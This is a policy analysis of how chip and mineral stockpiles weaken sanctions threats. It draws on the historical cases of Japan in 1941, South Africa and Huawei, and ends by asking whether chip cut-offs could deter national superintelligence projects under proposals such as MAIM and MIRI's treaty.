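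The last figure is the average for the twelve plants in TSMC's plan, and a packaging plant should cost much less than a chip factory. Spare capacity takes years to build, so it would not help in a crisis that starts next year, but it is the only option in the table that could replace Taiwan's output for more than a few months. *Silicon Triangle*, the Hoover Institution's 2023 study of the chip industry, makes a similar case for diversified manufacturing in its chapter *An Insurance Policy*, arguing that even modest spare capacity could serve as a base for expansion after a disruption.

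Since Arizona already makes advanced wafers, packaging plants outside Taiwan are probably the best use of the next few billion dollars. A stock of dies would then be useful, because the plants could package them while other factories increased production.

### Proposals for a strategic chip reserve

The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* proposed a stockpile of every kind of chip, from obsolete to leading-edge, because the United States depends on Asia even for simple packaging. The main objection, which the Hoover Institution raised in its 2023 study, is that American industry uses far too many different chips to store them like oil. Hoover recommended further study of a limited "smart" stockpile and suggested that the Pentagon buy key chips for important weapons years in advance.

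*An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposed building a Strategic Microelectronics Reserve through a common chip design and joint purchasing. If many products could use the same chip, one stockpile could protect all of them. This could work for simple chips, but companies that compete on performance are unlikely to agree on a standard accelerator.

For AI, the variety of chips is a weaker objection to stockpiling, because a few models make up most of the accelerators sold. Ageing and the shortage are stronger objections. While TSMC is selling everything it can package, each accelerator the government stores is one that a developer can't use. Storage makes more sense for the Pentagon's weapons, since a missile designed around a particular chip may need the same chip for decades.

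Another proposal would encourage American chip production without a stockpile. *Can Lutnick's Chip-for-Chip Idea Work?* (Brazil, 2025) examines Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 suggestion that companies should match the chips they import with chips made in the United States. This would give American factories customers in normal times, unlike capacity kept idle. But if the rule only counted chips, companies could meet it with cheap ones, leaving the supply of accelerators as dependent on Taiwan as before.

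### Are minerals as powerful a weapon as chips?

Global Rift argues that China's short extensions are a reminder that it can cut off supplies. There is good evidence for this, since China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths and its controls disrupted American factories within months. Defence contractors face a ban on Chinese rare earth magnets in American weapons from 1 January 2027, and their trade association says they could not manage it without waivers. Chip controls work more slowly, because Chinese developers keep the accelerators they already have.

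The opposing view is that minerals are easier to replace. Building a refinery is hard, dirty work, but the methods are old. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan helped the Australian company Lynas become a major supplier, whereas nobody has yet replaced ASML's EUV machines. Chipmakers can also outbid almost any other buyer for materials that make up a tiny part of their costs. Epoch AI thought that even a long war in Iran, which threatened supplies of several industrial materials, would probably not matter much for AI unless it escalated dramatically. It expected the same economics to apply to other inputs.

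For AI hardware, the second view is more convincing. Outbidding other buyers works only if sellers outside China have material, but most chipmaking uses need amounts small enough to store for years or buy through third countries. For cars and weapons, the first view is closer to the truth, at least until new refineries and magnet factories open. Idle car plants and missing missile parts may be enough to make American officials reconsider a chip control, even if every data centre keeps running.

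## How a stockpile changes the bargaining power of a sanctions threat

China's rare earth controls stopped some American production lines within months. A carmaker with two years' supply of magnets could have kept working while it found another supplier. A stockpile therefore reduces the sender's *leverage*, which is how far its threat can change the target's choice. Leverage depends on how much a cut-off would harm the target and how likely the sender is to carry it out.

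### A small model of the threat

Suppose a sender cuts off supplies today. The target's stock lasts until year *D*, and good enough substitutes arrive in year *M*. Between those dates the target loses *h* a year. If it discounts future losses at a rate *r*, the cut-off costs it

*h × (e^(−rD) − e^(−rM)) / r*

in today's terms, or nothing if the substitutes arrive before the stock runs out. With *h* = 1, *r* = 10 percent and *M* = 4, a target with no stock loses 3.3 units. With a two-year stock it loses 1.5. The stock covers half of the four years but removes more than half of the cost, because the earliest losses count the most.

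The target also has to consider how likely the sender is to carry out the threat. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected loss from refusing is 1.65 units without a stockpile and 0.74 with one. A target that would lose 1 unit by giving in should give in if it has no stockpile and refuse if it has one.

The table adds the price of the stock, assuming that each year of supply costs 0.4 units to buy early and hold.

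| Stock lasts (*M* = 4) | Cost of a cut-off | Expected cost at a 50% chance | Net gain from having stocked up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 years | 3.30 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 1 year | 2.35 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| 2 years | 1.48 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 3 years | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4 years | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

A two-year stockpile is the best choice here by a small margin, and at a 25 percent chance the target shouldn't stock up at all. Once the target has paid for the stock, the price no longer affects whether it should give in. Even if the sender never carries out the threat, it has made the target spend that money.

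The threat does not affect a project that finishes before year *D*. If a government needs 18 months to train a particular model and already has the chips, a threat to stop further deliveries gives it no reason to abandon the project. The government might still give in to protect its cloud companies or carmakers, which need chips for longer.

The model fits some goods better than others. For HBM, *D* is a fairly clear date. For accelerators, the harm builds up gradually, at the rate given by the endurance formulas. For chipmaking machines with enough spare parts, *D* may come later than *M*.

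Assuming equal harm each year also overstates the benefit of a stockpile for AI. If the harm from lacking new chips doubled every year, a two-year stock would remove only 23 percent of the total harm instead of 55 percent, since most of it would come in the last two years. A stock can also make the target complacent about developing substitutes. If a two-year stock of foreign chips delayed domestic ones by a year, the cut-off would cause 2.1 units of harm instead of 1.5.

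A stockpile may also change how likely the sender is to carry out a cut-off. Officials have less reason to impose one if they expect no result for two years. But a well-stocked customer was going to buy less anyway, so the exporter loses fewer sales by cutting it off. A threat against such a customer can therefore be believable even if carrying it out would achieve little.

### Threatened sanctions and spent ones

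Most of the evidence that sanctions threats work comes from disputes in which the threatening country never imposed sanctions. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, examined 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. Targets made significant concessions in 66.7 percent of the cases that ended before the United States imposed sanctions, but in only 41.7 percent of the cases in which it did.

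| Dispute | Success when only threatened | Success when imposed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 | 5 of 15 |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 | 20 of 38 |

Bargaining theory explains why imposed sanctions succeed less often than threatened ones. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather give in than suffer them should do so before they start. That leaves mostly targets that prefer the sanctions to giving in, or that doubt the sender is serious. In many of the environmental cases, the target gave in within days of learning that the threat was not a bluff. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that imposing sanctions was a mistake.

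A target with a stockpile has much less reason to give in within days. But Drezner's cases can't show how much difference this makes, because the United States was mostly threatening to restrict imports from the target or withdraw trade preferences, and a country can't stockpile future access to American customers. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites the closest support for the model, a result that threats of severe costs are far more effective than threats of mild ones. Since a stockpile lowers the cost, it should make concessions less likely.

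Once the sender has stopped deliveries, it can bargain by offering to resume them, but no longer by threatening to stop them. For the target with two years' stock, ending the cut-off is worth 1.5 units at the start, 1.6 after a year and 1.8 when the stock runs out. The value then falls to zero as the substitutes arrive. A sender that gives up because it sees no effect in the first year would quit before its offer was worth the most.

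China's request for looser HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks fits this pattern. Its stock of foreign memory was running down and its own manufacturers were not ready to replace it, so the United States had something valuable to offer. If CXMT can eventually make enough good memory, looser controls will be worth little to China.

For a sanctions threat to work, the target also has to believe that giving in won't lead to more demands. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models senders and targets that consider future disputes as well as immediate losses. A target that expects many more disputes has reason to resist even a demand it could meet, because conceding now could weaken its position in the next dispute. It also has more reason to stockpile, since one reserve can help it resist several threats.

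A threat can also weaken itself by giving the target time to stockpile. Afesorgbor found that trade rises under threat, which implies that some targets use the warning to buy more. If a target with half a year's stock obtains another half-year's supply before the deadline, the loss from a cut-off falls from 2.8 to 2.3 units.

### Do sales preserve dependence or build the stock?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that a country that keeps buying American accelerators will remain dependent on them. Opponents point out that China keeps the chips if sales stop. Both effects are real, and the model compares them. The table starts with a target that has half a year's stock and is four years from adequate domestic chips. It shows the loss a later cut-off would cause under different assumptions about the effects of one more year of sales.

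| Effect of another year of sales | Stock lasts (*D*) | Substitutes arrive (*M*) | Cost of a cut-off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.5 years | 4 years | 2.8 |
| Delays domestic chips by a year | 0.5 years | 5 years | 3.4 |
| Adds a year of stock | 1.5 years | 4 years | 1.9 |
| Does both | 1.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 |

If the sales both add to the stockpile and delay domestic chips, the sender loses leverage. For the sender to break even, each extra year of stock would have to delay domestic chips by almost a year and a half.

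Imported H200s seem unlikely to take much business from Huawei at the moment, because Chinese chipmakers already sell all the accelerators they can make. HBM supply limits their output more than demand does, so the imports add to China's compute. The argument for selling H200s to China would be stronger if Chinese factories had spare capacity, or if Chinese developers were about to give up Nvidia's software for good.

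In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued for selling H200s on the grounds that the strictest controls made sense only if superintelligence was close, and that AI progress had reached a plateau. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so the claim of a plateau no longer supports selling the chips. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman had also argued that the right level of control depended on the speed of progress, but they wanted tighter controls at every layer of the supply chain if superintelligence was achievable.

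Brookings' commercial argument, which doesn't depend on a plateau, was that controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. As evidence that the controls had limited effect, Brookings cited GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu had built entirely on domestic chips. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later fell behind schedule when it faced the loss of rented foreign compute. Evidently, domestic chips were good enough to build one model, but there weren't enough of them to replace all the company's other compute.

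A third position is to sell chips but withhold the means of making them. Matthew Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, sets it out in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, a chapter of the Hoover Institution's 2023 study. He calls it a "jet-engine strategy", because it restricts tools and subsystems rather than the final product. China's largest toolmaker, NAURA, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers, and other Chinese toolmakers rely on many of the same companies. Denying them these parts would keep China dependent on imported chips. Pottinger hopes this would make Chinese leaders less confident that their economy could withstand the supply shocks of a war over Taiwan.

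In the model, this strategy pushes *M* further away. It works best for ordinary chips, because every new car or washing machine needs them and factories have to keep ordering more. An accelerator keeps working for years after it is bought, so accelerator sales add to *D* even if the tool controls succeed. Pottinger himself notes that export controls tend to delay access rather than deny it.

A sender that wants to preserve its leverage should therefore keep deliveries small and frequent, close to what the buyer can install at once. The American volume cap doesn't ensure this, since buyers can take their whole allowance early. Renting out compute preserves leverage better because the customer can't store it. The American government used up some of this leverage when it restricted rentals in November 2026, in exchange for slowing Chinese developers immediately. It can still trade licences for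 concessions, at least until those developers find other compute.

### What refusing imports costs

A target can also reduce its exposure by refusing to buy. If Chinese companies have already learned to manage without H200s, threatening to withhold them gives the sender no leverage. Refusal also leaves more customers for domestic manufacturers, which may bring *M* closer. But the target then accepts a certain shortage now to avoid one that the sender might never have imposed.

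The target with half a year's stock and substitutes four years away would lose 2.8 units in a cut-off, or 1.4 on average if the chance of a cut-off is 50 percent. If refusing all imports brought the substitutes forward by a year, the target would lose 2.1 units for certain. Refusing imports is the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off is above 75 percent, or if it makes the substitutes available in about two years instead of four.

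Beijing's limits on the H200 are a partial version of this, since they allow exceptions for training. Under the model, the limits appear to sacrifice a lot for little benefit, because Chinese chipmakers that lack memory can't do much with extra orders. They make more sense if the government expects American threats to continue for decades, since a domestic industry would also reduce the damage from every later cut-off. The H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong are an odd compromise, since they don't displace Huawei's sales but remain available in an emergency.

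### Hidden and misjudged stocks

Neither side is likely to know *D* exactly. Suppose a sender believes the target has one year of stock when it really has three, and makes a demand that would cost the target 1 unit. At a 50 percent chance of a cut-off, the sender calculates that refusing would cost the target 1.2 on average, so it expects the target to concede. The target calculates an expected cost of 0.35 and refuses. The sender must then back down or impose a cut-off that will do little harm for three years.

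A sender that overestimates the stock may not make a threat that would have worked, and this mistake is harder to notice than the opposite one. A sender may also misjudge how much money the target has to buy substitutes. In the late 1930s, American experts confidently predicted that the war in China would bankrupt Japan. They didn't know that the Japanese government had hidden a large amount of dollars in New York, according to *Bankrupting the Enemy* (Miller, 2023). Officials who expect an opponent to soon run out of money have less reason to impose sanctions.

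Targets also misjudge their own stocks. A warehouse may contain the wrong generation of memory or machines that nobody can repair. A target that thinks it can last three years but can only last one would refuse the demand in the example above and then lose 2.3 units if the cut-off came.

Honest disclosure would prevent some of these mistakes, but the two sides have reasons to mislead each other. A target with a small stock wants to appear well supplied. A target with a large stock wants the sender to know that threats are useless, but publishing the figure could lead the sender to tighten controls before the stock grows further. A sender therefore has reason to doubt whatever the target announces. Even outside specialists with detailed trade data gave estimates of China's remaining HBM stock that differed by a factor of more than four.

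### Three stockpiles under embargo

Japan, South Africa and Huawei all built stocks against a threatened cut-off, with very different results.

| Case | Stock | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | 43 to 54 million barrels of oil | Forecasts ranged from 10 months to about two years | War after four months |
| South Africa, 1973 to 1993 | Secret, with room for 45 million barrels of oil at one site | It never ran out, because tankers kept arriving | Adaptation at high cost |
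| Huawei, from 2019 | Up to two years' supply of some chips | About two years for advanced phone processors, with greatly reduced sales | A domestic replacement after three years |

Japan's oil reserve initially helped to discourage sanctions. A British government study in 1937 concluded that an embargo would take one or two years to have an effect, even with American support, because Japan had large oil reserves and the war in China didn't use much oil. *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) describes this study and the wider reluctance to confront Japan. Britain and the United States did little to restrict Japan's economy in the following year, but fear of war and the need for American cooperation were at least as important as the oil reserve.

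Meanwhile, Japan still depended heavily on the countries it was preparing to resist. In 1940 the United States supplied 76.7 percent of Japan's petroleum imports and the Dutch East Indies 14.6 percent. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 16 Overview* notes that Japan kept buying American gasoline while preparing for an American embargo.

Foreign governments had only a rough idea of the size of Japan's oil stock. In June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported estimates from 6.0 to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure was closer to the truth, according to Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024). At the consumption rate he reported, the stock would last between one year and almost two. The higher figure is roughly 75 million barrels, at about seven barrels to the ton. Later estimates are much lower. A common one is 43 million barrels, and CIMSEC,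 a maritime security organisation, gives about 54 million, including 29 million for the navy. The attaché's preferred estimate was therefore probably at least 40 percent too high.

After Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze its assets, and from 1 August it effectively banned all oil exports to Japan. Miller argues that Roosevelt meant the freeze to be temporary, but that Dean Acheson and other officials turned it into a complete cut-off by denying Japan the dollars it needed. Lehmann (2009) finds instead that the embargo was deliberate and followed from a long-standing American policy. Whoever is right, the United States could no longer threaten to cut off Japan's oil, as it could have if it had kept licensing limited sales. It could only offer to resume sales, and in return it wanted Japan to withdraw from China.

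The reserve then set a deadline for Japan. At an imperial conference in early September, Teiichi Suzuki, the head of Japan's Planning Board, warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilian use (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). Other Japanese calculations gave the country up to two years. The estimates depended on how much fuel the fighting would use.

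Suzuki also estimated that if Japan could seize the important areas to the south in three or four months, it would start to receive oil and other materials after about six months and could use them fully after two years. An attack in December would therefore bring the first new oil in about June, just when he estimated the reserve would run out. Each month of waiting used up fuel without bringing Japan any closer to controlling the oil fields. Japan had no peaceful substitute that could arrive in time, since it used more than 30 million barrels of oil a year and made only about three million barrels of synthetic fuel.

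Under the *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. Two months into the cut-off, *Time* wrote that Japan would have to move before its oil ran out or give up its imperial ambitions.

In late October, Japanese leaders concluded that war should begin by early December at the latest, and oil was only one of their reasons. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution of the Empire's National Policy"* bases its military case on the growing strength of Japan's opponents. Air forces in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by a little over 10 percent in two months, and the armies in the Philippines and Malaya were gaining about 4,000 men a month. Japan's commanders would have wanted to attack early even with unlimited oil, but the shrinking reserve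 made it much harder to argue for waiting.

The reserve gave Japan the means to start the war. Japan then captured the oil fields, but American submarines and aircraft eventually sank most of the tankers that carried the oil home. As Okazaki and Okubo show, Japan also built merchant ships much faster and replaced some imported materials. Together with the captured oil, these changes allowed it to fight for more than three and a half years.

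South Africa had far more time because oil kept reaching it despite the embargo. Arab oil exporters stopped sales in 1973, but Iran kept supplying the country until its 1979 revolution. After that, South Africa bought through middlemen who concealed where their tankers were going. The United Nations General Assembly called for an oil embargo, but the Security Council never made one compulsory.

The government kept the size of its reserve secret. It stored crude oil in disused coal mines and in huge concrete tanks at Saldanha Bay, which could hold about 45 million barrels. If the country imported roughly 300,000 barrels a day, full tanks would replace all imports for about five months. But a reserve only has to cover what fails to arrive. With stock *S*, normal imports *u* and continuing imports *i*, it lasts

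*D = S / (u − i)*.

If 90 percent of the oil still arrived, the reserve in the same tanks would last more than four years. Smuggled chips extend a stockpile in the same way.

South Africa used the time to make more fuel from coal. Its state-backed company Sasol opened two large plants in the early 1980s. Together with an older plant, they came to provide roughly a third of the country's liquid fuel. President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the country had paid 22 billion rand more for oil between 1973 and 1984 than it normally would have. He also said that officials had sometimes told him there was only enough oil for a week.

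If Botha was right, outsiders had at times greatly overestimated South Africa's endurance. A strict blockade in one of those weeks might have forced a quick concession, but the governments that could have imposed one didn't know how low its oil stocks were, and the main Western powers opposed compulsory oil sanctions. The reserve probably helped to delay concessions by covering gaps between deliveries. It can't explain the timing of apartheid's end, since South Africa also faced internal revolt, a debt crisis and many other sanctions.

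The American government restricted Huawei's chip supply in stages, which gave the company well over a year to prepare before the most damaging control took full effect in September 2020. In May 2019 the government required licences for sales of American products to Huawei, but TSMC could still make the company's chips. Huawei's inventories rose by 73 percent that year, to 167 billion yuan, and Nikkei Asia later reported that it had stored up to two years' supply of some crucial American chips. In May 2020 the government extended its controls to the chips TSMC made for Huawei, but allowed another 120 days for those already in production.

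The stock helped Huawei keep supplying network equipment, but its phone business shrank sharply. The company shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper Honor brand to save Honor from the controls. Its total revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021. In late 2022, the market research firm Counterpoint found that Huawei had run out of its own advanced phone processors. Huawei released a phone with a new processor, made by SMIC, in August 2023.

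With a two-year stock and a substitute after three years, Huawei's cost in the model is 0.8 units, compared with 2.6 without the stock. The 0.8 figure is too low because the model assumes no harm until the stock runs out. Huawei made its processors last by selling far fewer phones, so it suffered much of the damage early. Any target that rations its stock will also suffer early, and the sender may see results well before year *D*.

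Huawei's stockpile gave it time to adapt. The stockpile can hardly have delayed a concession, because the American government never gave the company clear terms for ending the controls, which were mainly meant to deny it technology.

The stock also did not create a deadline for war, although TSMC's factories are on Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims. In 1941, Japan could hope to capture and repair the East Indies' oil wells, and it restored about three-quarters of their crude production by the end of 1943. As Pottinger argues, Taiwan's factories would struggle to produce much after an invasion, even if no bomb hit them, because they depend on Taiwanese workers and on daily support from American, Japanese and other foreign suppliers. A Chinese government running out of chips would therefore have much less to gain from seizing the factories than Japan had from seizing the oil wells.

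## Sanctions threats as a deterrent against superintelligence projects

A government that thinks a rival is close to superintelligence has far more at stake than in a trade dispute. It may fear that the rival will dominate it, or that the AI will escape control and harm everyone. These fears make a threat to cut off chips more believable, because the government would accept greater losses to carry it out. But the rival's leaders would also accept greater losses to build superintelligence if they expect it to bring them lasting security or dominance.

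### Economic pressure in MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang order MAIM's threats of sabotage by severity, so that a state can start with mild measures and give its rival a chance to stop. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the steps as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally broader hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence.

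Sanctions aren't on this ladder. The strategy includes chip controls, but in a separate part on nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come closer to the idea of a cut-off in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They mention this as one of several vulnerabilities of AI projects and don't say whether the blocking would be peaceful.

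MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the country worse off even if the project succeeds. Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips can do both, since it deprives the project of compute and hurts companies that need chips for ordinary business. A stockpile that the government can direct to the project mainly weakens deterrence by denial. It gives less protection against sabotage, because missiles or malware can destroy chips the country already has, though a reserve stored elsewhere could replace some of them.

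### Proposals that begin with sanctions

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others would normally try trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. In an emergency, they could go straight to cyber sabotage, chip seizures or military attack.

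The treaty would require members to track down the chips they already have, even though new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A rough calculation supports this. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a banned training run in about a month. SemiAnalysis thinks China has so many smuggled chips that 1,000 would be a tiny fraction of them.

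MIRI expects the stocks of countries outside the treaty to shrink slowly as chips wear out and become obsolete. Half of the chips could still be working after seven years. Better training methods would make the remaining chips more useful, so the draft treaty also bans research that would make training much more efficient. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, which would make it hard to build up a stock as a member and then leave with it.

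Another proposal is for an agreement among middle powers, countries that can't seriously compete to build superintelligence but would suffer if someone else did. The United States and China wouldn't need to join at the start. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and would restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If a country pursued increasingly dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would all impose it at once. In extreme cases they would claim a right to attack in self-defence.

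The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom together have about a quarter of the output but less than a tenth of the population. The countries with the most control over chipmaking tools and memory would therefore need India, or several other populous countries, to join them before the agreement could take effect.

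If they succeeded, they could badly damage American as well as Chinese projects. The United States depends on Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. But South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan all rely on American military protection, and the American government could press each separately to stay out of the agreement or leave it. Supporters of the agreement suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, but admit that it would need governments deeply convinced of the danger.

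If members imposed sanctions at the same time, they would avoid the kind of gap that let Chinese chipmakers order from Japan and the Netherlands in 2023. However, the superpowers could use a public membership count and published triggers to decide when to stock up. A superpower could buy memory, machines and spare parts while membership was still below 20 percent, and put off the most dangerous research until its warehouses were full.

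### Would leaders accept the cost?

One critic of the middle-power agreement objects that American or Chinese leaders who thought superintelligence was two to five years away would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. If complete isolation cost a country 10 percent of its national income each year and its project needed three more years, the total cost would be 30 percent of one year's income. If its leaders gave the project a 50 percent chance of success, continuing would be worthwhile to them if they valued success at more than 60 percent of one year's income. Leaders who expected success to bring lasting dominance would value it far more than that, and might also expect it to end the isolation.

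The threat looks like a stronger deterrent if the leaders worry about losing control of the AI, because even a technically successful project could be a disaster for them. They may also lose power at home long before the three years are over. The companies that do most of the project's work depend on foreign customers and investors, so they may want to stop even if their government doesn't.

The agreement's designers think the objection is reasonable and say they included a right of self-defence because of it. They expect that members would have to impose at least some of the penalties. They argue that if the superpowers raced anyway, harsh economic measures could still slow the projects and give middle powers time to prepare more serious military deterrence.

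Sanctions would then be a way to gain time, and how much would depend on the target's stockpile. Middle powers would probably need years to build forces that could threaten a superpower's data centres. If the target had already installed most of the chips it needed, sanctions might give the middle powers only a few months.

### How far would losing compute delay a project?

A 2026 simulation estimates how long attacks on AI hardware would delay superintelligence. It starts with a forecast of American and Chinese compute, based partly on Epoch AI's data. In the forecast, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. The simulation sets a target for *effective compute*, which is raw calculation adjusted for improvements in software. Those improvements depend partly on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments and AI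 assistants. The attack removes some of the compute, and the simulation measures how much later the attacked country reaches the target.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's data-centre compute once causes little delay, because new data centres soon replace the old ones. Destroying chip factories and advanced packaging plants can cause a delay almost ten times as long. These attacks work best early. Their effect levels off around the time governments would get clear evidence of danger from powerful models, because by then the target has installed most of the compute it needs.

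Attacking data centres and factories together adds little to the longest delay, but the attack remains effective until later in the project. The most extreme scenario adds strikes that destroy 90 percent of new compute every month, which causes much longer delays than a single attack. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The overall estimate is that attacks on compute would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

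The table shows why supply matters so much. It compares the effects of a country losing 90 percent of its installed compute with those of losing all new deliveries, assuming that its compute would normally grow 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's recent figure for the world.

| Time since the loss | Share of planned compute left if 90% is destroyed but deliveries continue | Share left if nothing is destroyed but deliveries stop |
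|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 100% |
| 6 months | 44% | 62% |
| 1 year | 65% | 38% |
| 2 years | 87% | 15% |

After about eight months, the country that only lost its deliveries has less compute than the one whose data centres were destroyed. A complete, peaceful cut-off could therefore hurt a long project more than a large military attack, though it would barely affect a project about to finish.

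In the simulation, a government could nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centres and factories by giving the leading company 90 percent of the surviving compute and having it stop serving customers. After an attack on factories alone, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

These findings about early action and pooling also apply to sanctions, because sanctions and attacks on chip factories both cut a project's supply of new chips. The findings about strikes on data centres don't apply, because sanctions don't affect chips that are already installed. The estimates for attacks on factories also overstate the effect of most sanctions. The simulated attack stops over 90 percent of new compute for years, including chips from the target's own factories, whereas China could still get chips from SMIC and from smugglers under American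 sanctions.

One advantage of a cut-off over an attack is that the sender can reverse it. If the target agrees to stop its project, deliveries can start again within weeks, whereas a destroyed chip factory takes years to rebuild. The simulation can't measure this advantage because its target never concedes. The target pays whatever it takes to build data centres on the original schedule, although real investors might refuse to fund them. The simulation also leaves out attacks on anything other than compute, and its results depend on a forecast that AI will greatly speed up AI research.

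### Why stockpiles push threats earlier

The fixed-goal calculation gives a rough idea of how much a stockpile matters. It assumes that compute would have grown 2.6-fold a year, software efficiency triples every year, and a tenth of the chips fail each year. With these figures, a complete cut-off roughly doubles the time a project still needs. The table also shows the effect of a reserve covering six months of planned growth, and of pooling that gives the project five times as much compute.

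| Planned time to the goal | Delay with no reserve | Delay with a six-month reserve | Delay with no reserve, but pooling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 years | 38 months | 32 months | 19 months |
| 2 years | 25 months | 19 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 13 months | 6 months | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | None | None |

For each month of reserve, the sender has to act a month earlier to cause the same delay. Few countries could hold a large reserve, because planned growth is so fast. Covering six months of planned growth takes a reserve equal to 61 percent of the chips the country has already installed, and covering a year takes 160 percent. Pooling costs much less and helps more. If software progress slowed without new chips, all the delays would be longer.

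Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest sabotage when a rival starts an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce superintelligence in months to years, which may leave enough time for sabotage but probably not for sanctions. If the recursion made software ten times as efficient each year and the project was six months from its goal, a complete cut-off would delay it by only about three months, or about half that if the project had a three-month reserve.

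MIRI proposes setting the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than a secret research project's progress, and a cut-off at that stage could still prevent the target from getting the compute it needs. But a data centre that could train a superintelligence looks much like one that serves ordinary customers. A government imposing sanctions would have to ask its companies and allies to give up large sales because of what the buyer might do with the chips several years later.

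Threatening a cut-off early can also make the problem worse. A country that fears a chip embargo has good reason to install its chips at once, rather than store them as it would oil, and this speeds up the project that worried the sender. If a threat led the target to install all its chips six months ahead of schedule, and the sender never carried it out, the project would reach its goal almost three months sooner under the same assumptions. Export caps and limits on chip production would reduce this effect, and a sender that can't impose either should be very reluctant to bluff.

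### Threats that a stock of chips can't blunt

If the target has plenty of accelerators, the sender can threaten to cut off something else the project needs. Withdrawing service from chip factories would gradually reduce the supply of new dies but would not affect accelerators already installed. The threat is therefore reasonable against a project that needs several more generations of chips, but nearly useless against one in its last year. A stockpile of lasers and other spare parts would delay the effect further.

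A rival would need sabotage to cut the power supply of a superpower's data centres. Data centres need energy constantly and can store only a little, which makes it look like a better target for sanctions. But China generates most of its electricity from domestic coal, water, wind and sunlight, and the United States produces more natural gas than it uses. Fuel sanctions could seriously disrupt Chinese transport and industry without turning off any accelerators. They would be more effective against smaller countries that host data centres and import their gas.

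A stockpile of chips and equipment doesn't protect against threats to the wider economy. Under the middle-power agreement's ban on imported AI services, for example, a company would lose future foreign customers, which it can't stockpile, and would have less money for new data centres. Broader embargoes would add pressure from people and businesses with no connection to AI. But they would cost the countries imposing them far more than a chip ban, and the target could retaliate with measures such as China's mineral controls. Leaders who see the project as a matter of national survival may still continue.

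If none of these threats works in time, the sender has to back down or use sabotage. A large stockpile can therefore protect a country from sanctions while making an attack on it more likely. For example, the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires milder measures first except when time is short. A country with a large hidden stock of chips and a project near completion would fit that exception.

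Sabotage would be a difficult alternative, though. Causing the multi-year delays in the simulation would require attacking several dozen sites, many of them in a country with nuclear weapons. Most governments would probably rather back down or limit themselves to covert cyberattacks that might achieve very little. A target that expects this has even more reason to stockpile.

### Slowing a project or persuading its government

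Most chip controls so far have aimed to slow China, with no offer to lift them if it stops a particular project. CSIS describes the controls as one half of a strategy to push China back as far as possible while the United States moves ahead towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. A government with that aim doesn't need the target to agree to anything, so it should cut off supplies as soon as it can, before the target stocks up.

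To persuade a target with sanctions threats, the sender has to hold some sanctions in reserve, say exactly what the target must stop doing, find a way to check that it has stopped, and convince it that deliveries will continue if it complies. After a complete cut-off, the target may doubt that the sender would resume deliveries, especially if the sender has said for years that it wants to stay far ahead.

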